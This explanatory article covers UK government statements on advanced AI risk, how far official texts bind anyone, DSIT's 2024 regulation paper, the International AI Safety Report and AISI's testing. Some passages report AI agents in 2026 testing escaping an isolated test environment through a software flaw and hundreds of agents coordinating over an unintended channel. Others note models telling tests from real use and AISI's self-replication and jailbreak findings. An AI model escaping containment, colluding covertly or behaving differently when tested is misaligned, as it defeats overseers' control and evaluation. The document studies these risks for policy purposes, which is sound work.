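# Government statements on the risks of advanced AI, and how they compare with binding law

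## What does it mean for a government to recognise a risk from advanced AI?

Since 2023, national governments have stated in official documents that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause grave harm, and several have named the loss of human control over AI systems among the dangers. These documents range from a minister's short reply to a member of Parliament up to statutes with fines, but most create no legal duty. How much a government has acknowledged depends on which risk it named, what kind of document it used, and whether it stated its own view or reported someone else's concerns.

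The United Kingdom is a useful example because its ministers have answered a series of parliamentary questions about loss of control, which puts their wording on record. It also hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025), which tests advanced models but has no power to regulate them.

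### Frontier AI and the three groups of risk

At Bletchley, the UK defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that can handle many kinds of task and whose abilities equal or surpass those "present in today's most advanced models". *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), a policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), includes this definition but mostly uses the term "highly capable general-purpose AI". Because the definition depends on the most advanced models of the day, it does not need amending every year, but a company cannot tell from it whether a future rule would cover its next model. Lawmakers who want a fixed line often use a compute threshold, which applies a rule to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, or to their developers. The definition also excludes narrow systems, such as a model that works only in biology,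 however powerful they are. DSIT accepted that these might need their own rules later.

DSIT sorted the risks into societal harms, misuse risks and autonomy risks.

Societal harms arise unintentionally from the ordinary use of AI. In a hypothetical case from DSIT, an accountancy firm buys an off-the-shelf recruitment tool, which rejects a clearly suitable applicant, who then files a discrimination claim. The tool is built on a foundation model (a large model that other companies adapt for their own products) that a foreign developer trained on biased employment records. The law would commonly hold the accountancy firm liable, although the firm may have little ability to find the fault.

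Misuse means deliberately using AI to do harm. DSIT's examples were cyberattacks and the design of weapons. In November 2026 an attack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefits system. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reported Prime Minister Andy Burnham's view that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools had enabled it, though investigators had not finished their work.

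Autonomy risks come from AI systems that act with little human oversight. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to Parliament on 7 September, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) described incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had reported over the summer. Operators had left AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks in many steps, to work on their own for hours or days. One agent exploited an unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through a channel that nobody had meant them to have. These incidents all happened in testing or development, sometimes after operators had deliberately lowered safeguards. Narayan wrote that existing good security practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them.

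Loss of control goes further, in that AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily regain control. AISI stopped the relevant work once it detected its own incident, so at least that incident was not a loss of control.

Other texts define loss of control differently. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", while the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* required "no clear path to regaining control". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) presents the two together. The report's 2026 edition, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), covers only cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The agents of summer 2026 arguably meet the European definition, since their operators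 could not reliably direct them, but on the published account they do not meet the report's 2026 definition. Officials who agree on all the facts could therefore disagree about whether loss of control has already happened.

None of these definitions requires the AI to be hostile. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both control that people cede passively and control that AI systems actively undermine. According to the House of Lords Library, which briefs peers before debates, people cede control passively when they stop supervising AI systems because the decisions come too fast or are too opaque to check, or because competition pushes firms to automate more than they can oversee. The Library says AI systems actively undermine control either because someone built them to resist it or because they are misaligned, meaning that their behaviour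 conflicts with what people intended.

The UK government has been slow to define loss of control. In July 2025 RAND, a research organisation, recommended a clear, shared definition in a study the government had commissioned. In February 2026 an MP asked how DSIT defined the term and whether other departments shared its definition. Narayan replied on 5 March without giving a definition (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The reply was identical to another Narayan gave that day, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), to a question about how departments were preparing for a loss of control event.

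*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert assessment that grew out of the Bletchley summit, uses another common grouping of the risks: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts loss of control under malfunctions, next to ordinary unreliability. It puts "autonomy" under systemic risks, where the word means people's capacity to think and choose for themselves, not the machine's independence as in DSIT's scheme. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier and dropped bias, so it does not cover DSIT's example of the rejected job applicant.

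### Kinds of official text and their legal force

Only statutes and treaties, the last two rows below, are legally binding. The other five are ordered roughly by how awkward each is to retract.

| Kind of text | Whom it binds | What happens if they ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Minister's speech or written answer | Nobody; ministers owe Parliament accuracy | Opponents quote it back |
| Discussion paper | Nobody, including the department that wrote it | Nothing |
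| Policy paper presented to Parliament | Nobody in law; the government that issued it, politically | MPs and committees ask why; a new government can drop it |
| Joint declaration | Nobody in law; the signatory governments, politically | Diplomatic embarrassment |
| Company's voluntary commitment | The company, by its own word | Bad publicity; no court or regulator can enforce the promise as such |
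| Statute | Everyone within its scope | Fines, orders or prosecution, if some body has the power and staff to act |
| Treaty | The states that ratify it | Other states can protest, retaliate or, where the treaty allows, go to a tribunal |

According to the Institute for Government, a think tank, the ministerial code requires ministers to correct inadvertent errors in what they tell Parliament. It also expects ministers who knowingly mislead Parliament to offer their resignation, although nobody can compel them to. The Speaker of the Commons, Lindsay Hoyle, has declined to rule on whether statements are accurate. The rule concerns whether a statement is true when the minister makes it, so a minister who sincerely promises a law and later abandons the idea has not misled Parliament.

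Policy papers can look more forceful than they are. DSIT's 2024 paper, a Command Paper, has the words "by Command of His Majesty" on its title page, but according to The National Archives' *Types of parliamentary paper*, the command is nominal and a minister presents the paper. Erskine May's *Command papers*, part of the standard guide to parliamentary procedure, describes them as papers that the government thinks will interest Parliament but that no statute requires it to present. Some are green papers, which present proposals before the government has decided. Others are white papers, which UK Parliament's *White Papers* defines as setting out proposals for future legislation, sometimes with a draft bill. The National Archives' *Should a document be a Command Paper?* advises departments not to use either term in titles because neither has a formal definition.

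Discussion papers and expert reports are further from policy, even when they look official. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a Crown copyright notice and a foreword by a UK minister, and AISI staff helped to run its secretariat, but its disclaimer states that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. Governments do put their names to joint declarations, and the UK has signed some that mention loss of control, including the Bletchley Declaration of 2023. However, the House of Lords Library describes what the UK agreed to by signing as "non-statutory principles".

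A statute differs from all of these only if somebody enforces it. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. A bill binds nobody until Parliament passes it. A treaty creates obligations between states, so its place at the end of the table does not mean it is simply a stronger statute. In the UK, those obligations would normally apply to a company only after Parliament had written them into domestic law.

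### Reporting a fear, sharing it, and calling for action

The wording of a statement matters as much as the type of document it appears in. Recognition is weakest when a government only reports what other people think. For example, DSIT wrote in 2024 that "some experts are concerned" that humans will increasingly rely on AI for important decisions. That sentence would be true even if the department thought the experts were wrong.

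In December 2025 an MP asked about AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control", a phrase Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic security service MI5, had used in a public speech that October. The minister, Narayan (2025), replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the possibility of losing control "is taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention". He attributed the concern to experts, although the head of a state agency had also raised it. The only view the government expressed as its own was that the possibility warrants close attention. The House of Lords Library quoted the minister's sentence to support its statement that current and previous governments had acknowledged the risk, which is a fair but generous reading of it.

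By March 2026 the minister's answers no longer included those three words. It would be a mistake to read much into the weaker wording, because funding for research on alignment, meaning methods for building AI that reliably does what people intend, had grown. Narayan had put it at up to £15 million in December, and in March the figure was up to £27 million.

In a stronger form of recognition, the government states its own view. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a House of Lords answer given for the government on 7 November, Baroness Lloyd (2025) wrote of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence that "the possibility of their development must be taken seriously". Artificial general intelligence means AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work, and superintelligence means AI that could outdo them at every mental task. Lloyd repeated the wording in a second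 *Artificial Intelligence* answer (2025) on 17 December, the same day Narayan told the Commons about "many experts". The two ministers' statements are compatible, because Lloyd's concerns whether such systems might be developed and Narayan's concerns whether people might lose control of them. Lloyd did not say who must take the possibility seriously. Narayan specified the government in the October 2026 speech, saying that the public was right to expect it to take the warnings extremely seriously, "And we do."

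A government can take a risk seriously without doing anything new about it. The strongest form of recognition calls for action, as Burnham did on 30 November 2026: "Nations must urgently come together to draw a line in the sand". Conditional promises fall between the second form and this one. Narayan wrote in March that the government would legislate "where needed", on evidence of serious gaps, and said in October that it would do so "wherever necessary". In both statements, Narayan accepted that a law may be required but left the government to decide when.

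### Five questions for any official statement

1. Which risk does it name?
2. How likely do its authors think the risk is?
3. Who must act?
4. By when?
5. What follows if they do not?

Governments asked about one AI risk often answer about another. On 20 May 2026, in a Commons exchange recorded by Westminster Brief, an MP asked a minister about existential risks from advanced AI and about replacing voluntary commitments with enforceable standards. The minister described the rules that already apply where people use AI, and then new powers over unregulated chatbots. These are real measures, but they address a different danger from the existential risks the MP raised.

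Burnham's statement of 30 November does well on the first question. The Prime Minister named recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement, and the loss of control that could follow. He said the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point", which suggests the risk is growing, but he did not estimate its likelihood. A letter to Burnham from the AI Security Institute (2026), which the government published the same day, gives reason to worry but does not seem to include an estimate either. According to The Straits Times report *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems.

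Burnham called on "nations" to agree and asked AI companies to be transparent. His deadline is loose, as he wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety sometime during the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. AISI is to publish details of proposed standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami. The statement sets no consequences for countries that stay out or companies that decline.

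By contrast, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, covered in the same announcement, specifies both the risk and who must act on it. The risk is disruption from cyberattacks. Those who must act include data centres, managed IT providers and providers of essential services such as health, energy and water. They would have 24 hours to report a serious attack and would face tougher fines for cutting corners. Parliament had not yet passed the bill when Burnham spoke.

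## What did the UK government say about advanced AI in 2024?

In February 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wrote that every country would eventually have to legislate on AI, and it listed the conditions under which the UK would consider doing so. Ten months earlier the department had thought it was too early to regulate even the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. Both statements were made under Rishi Sunak's Conservative government.

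### What the government had said in 2023

DSIT presented the earlier document, a white paper, to Parliament on 29 March 2023. The 2024 paper has the same main title and is the government's formal response to the consultation on the white paper. The white paper set out five principles for existing regulators to apply in their own fields: AI should be safe and secure, people should be able to find out when and how it is used, it should treat them fairly, somebody should be answerable for it, and those it harms should be able to challenge a decision and obtain a remedy. The principles had no legal force, and DSIT planned no new AI regulator. It expected to eventually require regulators by law to "have due regard" to the principles, unless the principles worked well enough without a law.

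DSIT thought that specific rules for foundation models would risk stifling innovation and slowing the adoption of AI. It suggested a possible future legal duty to report models above a certain size, as a way to track the computation used to train them. It mentioned existential risk from artificial general intelligence as an example of the "high impact but low probability" risks that a central government team would monitor. It also wrote that a pro-innovation approach "involves tolerating a certain degree of risk".

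The UK government published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper on capabilities and risks, in October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit. Its opening page states that it "does not represent a policy position" of the government. One of its three headings for risks was loss of control. According to passages reproduced in a forum post, *UK Government publishes “Frontier AI”*, the paper reported that many experts considered loss of control a real possibility that "could be permanent and catastrophic". It also called this kind of catastrophe "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". Such a catastrophe would require AI systems to control something important, such as military or financial systems, either because people had handed over control or because the systems had gained it.

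The UK government's discussion paper also makes an economic argument that DSIT returned to in 2024. A company that emits carbon does not pay for most of the damage, so it has too little reason to cut its emissions. The paper suggests that AI developers might be in a similar position, because society as a whole would bear many of the harms. Competition makes this worse, since a developer that commits alone to strict safety standards may fall behind its rivals.

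In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given at the Royal Society on 26 October, Sunak (2023) said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely. He said that people did not need to lose sleep over this and that some experts thought it would never happen, but that leaders had a responsibility to take such warnings seriously and act. He also said that the public should not rely on AI companies "marking their own homework". Even so, the UK's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because of a presumption in favour of innovation and the difficulty of writing sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". The government would instead build its own capacity to test models, starting with a new AI Safety Institute.

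The CBI (2023), which represents British employers, welcomed the government's refusal to rush to regulate but also wanted support for "immediate effective governance". In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute disputed Sunak's second reason. He called it "overly bleak" to suggest that nobody understands AI, given how much research had gone into explaining how it works and reducing its social and ethical risks. His objection is strong for harms such as bias in a recruitment tool but weaker for the most advanced models, because the discussion paper described safety testing of those models as ad hoc, without established standards or a scientific grounding.

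### Two paragraphs on autonomy risks

DSIT published its response on 6 February 2024, after receiving 409 written submissions and speaking to 364 people in workshops, roundtables and meetings. In a footnote, DSIT explained that it had previously called its third category of risk, autonomy risks, "loss of control". The new name is milder and covers more.

DSIT devoted only two paragraphs to what it was doing about autonomy risks, compared with 22 on societal harms and nine on misuse. In the first of the two, it reported that experts worry about growing reliance on AI, and that some believe future AI agents may be able to "actively reduce human control and increase their own influence". The department did not endorse this belief, but it concluded from new research on AI agents that "we may need to consider potential new measures".

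In the second paragraph, DSIT noted that the likelihood of autonomy risks "is debated", then set out how it would address them. It said that new responsibilities for developers would bring accountability and oversight, and that AISI would continue testing powerful systems for potentially hazardous capabilities.

The next 23 paragraphs detail those responsibilities, so DSIT gave frontier AI more thought than the short passage on autonomy suggests. However, very little of the case for new duties depends on loss of control being likely. Most of it concerns the more ordinary problem that British regulators often lack authority over the companies with the most influence on a model's safety.

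### Why frontier AI falls between regulators

DSIT still preferred to regulate how people use most AI, because the danger depends on the setting. A chatbot poses different risks when it summarises an article than when it gives medical advice, and a medical regulator is better placed than a general one to judge the risks of medical advice.

Dividing oversight among existing regulators works poorly when thousands of products share one model. DSIT gave the example of a model behind automated processes in both healthcare and recruitment. If nobody notices that the model's outputs are biased, both patients and job applicants could suffer discrimination. The health regulator would see one part of the problem and the equality regulator another, and neither would be responsible for the model itself. In DSIT's words, general-purpose systems do not "fit neatly within the remit of any one regulator".

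The law also tends to apply to companies that deploy AI, such as the accountancy firm in DSIT's recruitment example, rather than to developers, who are better placed to find and fix faults in the underlying model. DSIT found that many regulators "can struggle to enforce existing rules" on developers. In a note to clients, the law firm Cooley likewise took the passage to mean that the rules are written for problems that arise where companies deploy AI, while developers have much of the control over the risk.

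Existing law already applies to AI developers, and DSIT did not claim otherwise. The Information Commissioner's Office can act against them for misusing personal data, competition and consumer law applies to them, and the medicines regulator can order unsafe medical devices off the market. But these powers cover particular kinds of harm, and none was designed for general-purpose models. DSIT concluded that existing regulation covers such systems least, even though they present "some of the greatest potential risk".

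Responses to the consultation supported this diagnosis. Most respondents disagreed that applying the five principles through existing law would allocate legal responsibility for AI fairly and effectively, but they did not agree on who should be liable instead.

### Voluntary measures and commercial incentives

In early 2024 the government relied on promises from AI companies. Before the Bletchley summit it had asked seven frontier AI companies to publish their safety policies, and all seven did. Leading companies had also pledged to give AISI priority access to their systems. DSIT had published a guide to nine safety practices that a good policy might contain, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and giving outsiders a way to report flaws.

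DSIT valued these voluntary arrangements partly because the government could see which measures worked before making any of them compulsory. It also said they might fail, because companies were competing intensely to release more capable systems and "it may be the case that" their "commercial incentives are not always aligned with the public good". It expected voluntary governance to become much harder if more firms learned to build highly capable systems, presumably because the government would have more companies to persuade and monitor.

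This repeats the discussion paper's argument about incentives, but in a paper that represented government policy. The same document also reported that a voluntary approach had already failed. A working group of AI developers and copyright holders had tried to write a code of practice on the use of protected works in training, but DSIT acknowledged that they would not be able to agree on an effective one. Because the two sides had directly opposed interests, their failure to agree is only limited evidence of how companies would behave on safety.

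### When the government would legislate

DSIT's main forecast, made in the summary and again in paragraph 76, was that the challenges of AI "will ultimately require legislative action in every country" once governments understood the risks better. In paragraph 60, it wrote more cautiously that countries will want binding measures if capabilities keep growing exponentially and if voluntary measures prove too weak for the risk, which the department thought "could be the case". None of these passages gives a date, so the forecast is hard to prove wrong.

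Paragraph 76 also contains the UK's own test. The government would consider binding measures only if all of the following were true:

1. Existing mitigations are no longer adequate.
2. The government has identified interventions that would reduce the risks in a targeted way.
3. Ministers are not sufficiently confident that all relevant parties will carry out voluntary measures effectively.
4. Existing legal powers cannot deal with the risks effectively.
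5. Ministers are confident that mandatory rules would significantly reduce the risks without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

The five conditions guide ministers but do not bind them. Even if all were met, the government would only "consider" legislating. DSIT named nobody outside government to judge whether the conditions were met, and it did not say what evidence would be needed or how often anyone would check.

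They also vary in how hard they are to meet. The third refers to *all* relevant parties, so one company's refusal to cooperate could be enough to satisfy it. DSIT had already come close to answering the fourth when it assessed that existing law was unlikely to affect the organisations building these systems "in a way that sufficiently mitigates risk". The second was plainly unmet in February 2024, since the department was still asking which duties to impose.

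The fifth condition is the most demanding because it makes uncertainty a reason to wait. DSIT made a serious argument that a law passed too early could miss the real risks, soon become out of date, or deprive people of useful technology. Parliament can take a year or more to pass a bill, and the most advanced models may change a great deal in that time. But a test that requires confidence, while reasonably good for harms that build up gradually and leave evidence, such as discrimination in hiring, works less well for loss of control. Experts disagree even about whether that risk is real, and the first clear evidence of it might be a serious accident.

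### Thresholds and possible duties

Any law would apply only to the few developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. To identify them, DSIT proposed "dynamic thresholds", which the government could adjust as the technology advanced. The first thresholds might combine two indicators of what a model can do, training compute and capability benchmarking. Capability benchmarking means testing a model's abilities in areas where high ability could bring high risk.

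Training compute and benchmarks each make up for a weakness in the other. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, so a rule based on it can apply early, but compute does not directly measure what the model can do. Benchmarks measure dangerous capabilities more directly, but they require a working model. Half of those who answered the consultation's questions on foundation models thought compute an inadequate basis for rules, and some preferred to look at capabilities and uses. DSIT accepted that compute was imperfect, but replied that some controls might have to be in place before anyone knew what a model could do, which would require "limited and careful use of proxies".

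A fixed compute threshold would also become less effective over time. The UK government had reported in its discussion paper that better algorithms roughly halved the computation needed for a given level of performance each year, at least for vision and language models. At that rate, three years after Parliament set a threshold, a developer could use one eighth of the computation to match a model that had only just reached it, and the new model would escape the rule. Cheap improvements after training, such as giving a model better tools, add to the problem. DSIT's word "dynamic" suggests that it understood this, but it did not say who would change the thresholds or whether Parliament would have to approve each change.

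On duties, DSIT gave examples and made no choice among them:

- transparency, for instance about the data used in training
- risk management, accountability and corporate governance
- action against misuse or unfair bias, before or after training

The government was also exploring stronger ideas from the consultation, including model licences and permits that a developer would need before putting a model on the market. Under a licensing system, an official can refuse permission, whereas a transparency duty lets a company go ahead once it has disclosed the required information.

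DSIT considered the open release of models, which lets anyone download and modify them, beneficial overall for innovation and accountability. But it also saw "an emerging consensus" on exploring testing for dangerous capabilities before release, including for open models. Testing before release matters especially for these models because a developer cannot recall one after people have copied it.

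### The questions DSIT left open

DSIT ended its case for binding measures with ten groups of questions that it had yet to answer. Several had to be settled before anyone could draft a bill: which risks a law should address, what new powers regulators would need, how they would enforce the rules, and whether civil or criminal liability would have to change. The department also asked how to avoid shutting smaller firms out of the market, whether certain capabilities should trigger controls on open release, and whether developers should have a duty to consider risks to "humanity at large".

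DSIT's most far-reaching question was in the group about developers' obligations: "At what stage could it be necessary to pause model development?" Earlier in the paper, DSIT noted that some people had proposed a pause and said voluntary testing might help build agreement on the issue. A few respondents to the consultation had supported moratoriums, bans or limits. DSIT did not suggest what might justify a pause, how long one should last or who could order it. It is still notable that a department so keen on innovation asked *when* a pause could become necessary.

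DSIT said it would work on the questions with experts and other countries over the following months and publish the findings in a series of discussion papers.

### What AISI was for

The government wanted to understand the risks before legislating, and DSIT gave AISI the job of improving that understanding. DSIT began its description of the institute by admitting that frontier developers were building systems that "outpace the ability of government and regulators to make them safe". It therefore described the government's first challenge as "one of knowledge".

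AISI had three functions. It would evaluate advanced AI systems for safety-relevant abilities, security and effects on society. It would carry out basic safety research, including work that companies might neglect. It would also share information with other governments, companies, academics and the public, voluntarily and within privacy law. Its remit covered both open and closed models, and it had already agreed partnerships with its American counterpart and the government of Singapore.

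DSIT said AISI would not declare any system "safe", because it was unclear whether existing methods could support such a verdict. It hoped the evaluations would give early warning of some of the most concerning risks. If AISI found a potentially dangerous capability, it would, where appropriate, discuss safety measures with the developer and work with the parts of government responsible for risk and regulation. AISI would have no power under this mandate to hold back a release. A developer that disagreed with its findings could go ahead unless another body had the legal power to intervene, and DSIT had just explained why there might be no such body.

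### Promises with dates and money

DSIT set deadlines for many of its plans, most of them within 2024. The table includes goals from existing programmes that DSIT repeated in the paper.

| When | What the government said would happen |
|---|---|
| "Shortly" or "soon" | An update on how AISI evaluates models; a full report on possible AI scenarios for 2030; a call for evidence on AI and trust in information; further proposals on copyright |
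| "Over the coming months" | Discussion papers on the open questions about regulating highly capable AI |
| Spring 2024 | A steering committee of government and regulators; consultation on a register of AI risks and on how to evaluate the regulatory framework; a call for views on securing AI models; a pilot advice service for innovators, run by four regulators; an introduction to AI assurance (ways of checking that systems are trustworthy); guidance on AI in recruitment; AI skills guidance and a skills framework; findings from education hackathons; the first international scientific report on AI safety |
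| 30 April 2024 | Published plans from 14 regulators on how they were approaching AI |
| Summer 2024 | Talks with experts on measures for highly capable AI, including open release; updated guidance for regulators |
| Before the next AI safety summit | An international dialogue on interference in elections |
| End of 2024 | An update on new responsibilities for developers of highly capable general-purpose AI; a revised guide to safety practices; a minimum standard for companies selling AI products |
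| During 2024 | A requirement for central departments to publish records of the algorithmic tools they use; growth of DSIT's AI teams from over 160 people to more than 270; a transport AI strategy; work on screening orders for synthetic DNA; security rules for internet-connected consumer products |
| 2030 | Resilience to a range of biological risks |

The end-of-year update on developers' responsibilities mattered most for frontier AI, because it was the only step towards binding rules that had a date. But DSIT promised only to publish the update, and set no date for a bill. In 2023 DSIT had also expected to introduce a legal duty on regulators, but now it would only keep the idea "under review".

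The UK government's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, the press release issued with the response, advertised "over £100 million" in funding. The separate sums announced that day total £127.6 million, and the money went mainly to research.

| Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|
| £80 million | Nine AI research hubs, in fields such as healthcare, chemistry and mathematics |
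| £19 million | 21 projects on trustworthy and responsible AI |
| £10 million | Skills and tools for regulators |
| £9 million | Research partnerships with the United States on responsible AI |
| £7.6 million | A second phase, to 2027/28, of an arts and humanities programme on responsible AI |
| £2 million | Research on what responsible AI means in areas such as education, policing and the creative industries |

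The £19 million came from a £250 million technology fund that the government had already announced. Regulators received about 8% of the total, although the whole approach depended on them and some had told DSIT that they lacked expertise in AI.

The government also restated older commitments: over £1.5 billion for public supercomputers, £38 million for AI projects in developing countries (with an initial focus on Africa), and £100 million for AISI. Sunak had said in October that £100 million was already invested in an AI taskforce, so the AISI figure was probably the same money.

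### Reactions at the time

The press release quotes eight supporters. Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Amazon and the AI company Cohere welcomed the flexible approach, the reliance on existing regulators or the balance between safety and innovation. None of the four mentioned the proposed binding requirements, which would have applied to companies like them, though Amazon came closest by supporting "guardrails". The trade body techUK wanted the government to move "at speed", mainly on funding for regulators and coordination between them.

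Two research organisations singled out the binding requirements. Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank working on extreme risks, was pleased by the "firm recognition that new legislation will be needed". He hoped for further news within "weeks and months", much sooner than DSIT's own timetable. In its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* for the 2023 consultation, the centre had already welcomed the recognition that foundation models might need different rules. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI was glad that the government had acknowledged a gap in how companies develop and release the models that use the most computing power.

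The government's press release leaves out critics, some of whom had already responded to the consultation. Half of respondents thought DSIT had struck the right balance, but others felt that it put innovation and growth ahead of safety. Some had asked for AI legislation and a dedicated regulator.

Computer Weekly's *UK government responds to AI whitepaper consultation* contrasted the response with a July 2023 study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society. The institute had found that "large swathes" of the UK economy were unregulated or only partly regulated, which left it unclear who would scrutinise AI in areas such as recruitment, policing and education. DSIT accepted that its approach might miss the developers of frontier models, but it still relied on sector regulators to handle most uses of AI, and the institute's criticism applies to that part of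 the policy. If the institute was right, some uses had no effective regulator, and new duties on a few developers would solve only part of the problem. DSIT promised to review gaps in regulators' powers but gave no date for finishing.

### Labour's manifesto and the King's Speech

Sunak's government left office before it could publish its end-of-year update. Labour won the general election of 4 July 2024, and Keir Starmer became Prime Minister.

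Labour's manifesto had promised "binding regulation" for the few companies that build the most advanced models. This was much the same group as DSIT's "small number" of developers, but Labour promised to introduce binding measures without conditions, whereas DSIT would consider them if its conditions were met. The manifesto did not give a date or specify what the companies would have to do.

The wording became more cautious once Labour was in power. The new government set out its plans on 17 July in the King's Speech, which ministers write and the monarch reads out to open a session of Parliament. It said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on those developing "the most powerful artificial intelligence models". This still went further than DSIT had in February, because ministers now said they wanted a law, whereas DSIT had asked whether one was needed.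 But promising to "seek to establish" legislation is weaker than promising to introduce it, and "appropriate" left nearly everything in DSIT's ten groups of questions unresolved. The government also published a list of about 40 bills for the session, none of which was an AI bill.

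## What evidence do the official warnings rest on?

When the UK government called loss of control "hotly disputed" in October 2023, it had few test results of its own. It now also draws on an international group of experts who review the research, and on AISI's own tests. AISI has strong evidence about what models can do, but its evidence about how they behave when working alone is newer and harder to interpret. The government still depends largely on companies' own figures for how much AI is speeding up AI development.

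### The International AI Safety Report

DSIT published the interim edition in May 2024, shortly before an AI summit in Seoul. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired the project from the start. Thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations nominated an advisory panel for the interim edition, but the experts who wrote the text had the final say. Seventy-five people contributed. The first full edition followed in January 2025, and the second, with more than 100 contributors, in February 2026.

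Shorter updates to the *International AI Safety Report* come out between full editions. The second, from November 2025, covers how developers manage risk. Developers were adopting "defence-in-depth", which means using several layers of safeguards so that one failure does not leave a model unprotected. Bengio saw many opportunities to strengthen existing techniques and develop new ones.

The International AI Safety Report gives no probability for loss of control and instead describes the range of expert opinion. The interim edition reported that experts disagreed about how plausible it was, when it might happen and how hard it would be to prevent. The January 2025 edition reported broad agreement that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities. Experts still disagreed about the next several years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought the chance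 modest but worth attention because the harm would be so severe.

In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues still judged that existing systems could not cause a loss of control. However, the systems were improving at relevant skills, such as working without help, and models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. The 2026 edition also defines loss of control more strictly than the 2025 edition, so its more cautious passages do not necessarily mean that the experts had become less worried.

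The report's main weakness as evidence is that it reviews other people's research, which takes time. The 2026 edition came out months before that summer's incidents.

Ministers have still relied on the report. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, sent the first full edition to the chair of the Commons science committee, according to his letter of 29 January (Kyle, 2025). In another letter, about AISI, he cited the report for the possibility that risks could come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He wrote that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, but that "we cannot afford to ignore them". Kyle went a little further than the experts, who had recorded a disagreement, by drawing a conclusion about what to do.

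### AISI's tests up to the end of 2025

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, and studies whether AI systems could escape human control. Its *Our Research Agenda* describes more than 80 automated cyber tests and 50 tasks on self-replication, a system's ability to copy itself to other computers without help. Researchers broke self-replication into the smaller abilities it would require and tested each one in mock environments.

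The AI Security Institute published its first results in May 2024, from tests that April on five publicly available models, which it identified only by colour. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, the models could complete cybersecurity challenges at about high-school level but struggled with university-level ones. Only two could finish even short tasks as agents, and none could handle complex plans with many steps. All five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals).

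The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI) gives results from two years of testing. It was AISI's first public analysis of trends, published on 18 December 2025 and covering more than 30 models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). AISI found that abilities were improving quickly in every area it tested. In some areas, performance was doubling every eight months, a rate that would raise it eightfold in two years.

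Some of these tests compared people with and without AI help, which is better evidence of danger than a model's score on a quiz. In one, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology procedure, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI checked the plans' feasibility in a laboratory.

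Experts at the AI Security Institute (AISI) needed about 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse as another's. Companies guard against biological misuse more heavily than most other kinds. In other areas, protection varied greatly with the company, the type of request and whether anyone could download the model. AISI also cautioned that a model's compliance with a harmful request may not indicate much risk, because the answer could be wrong or useless to a novice.

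The institute found that some of the abilities a system would need to evade human control, including self-replication, were improving. It described loss of control itself as hypothetical, uncertain and "taken seriously by many experts". The minister Kanishka Narayan had used the same five words in the Commons the day before, so the phrase may simply have come from the institute's draft, though it reads like a way of distancing himself from the concern.

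At the end of 2025, AISI had good evidence that models were becoming able to do dangerous things. But the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that AISI had not seen models behave harmfully of their own accord in its tests. It also cautions that the results are neither a prediction nor an assessment of risk in the real world.

### The evaluations of 2026

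In April 2026 AISI's work led directly to an official warning. Anthropic had withheld its new model, Mythos, from general release because of its skill at finding software flaws, but gave AISI access to test it. On 15 April two ministers, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), told business leaders in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* that AI was becoming able to do work that had previously required rare expertise. According to Wiggin's *Government publishes open letter to businesses*, the ministers reported AISI's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model.

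The AI Security Institute found that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trend. Open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, down from the six to ten months that the institute had measured through most of 2025. With a smaller gap, abilities similar to those of a leading company's models become available sooner without that company's safeguards.

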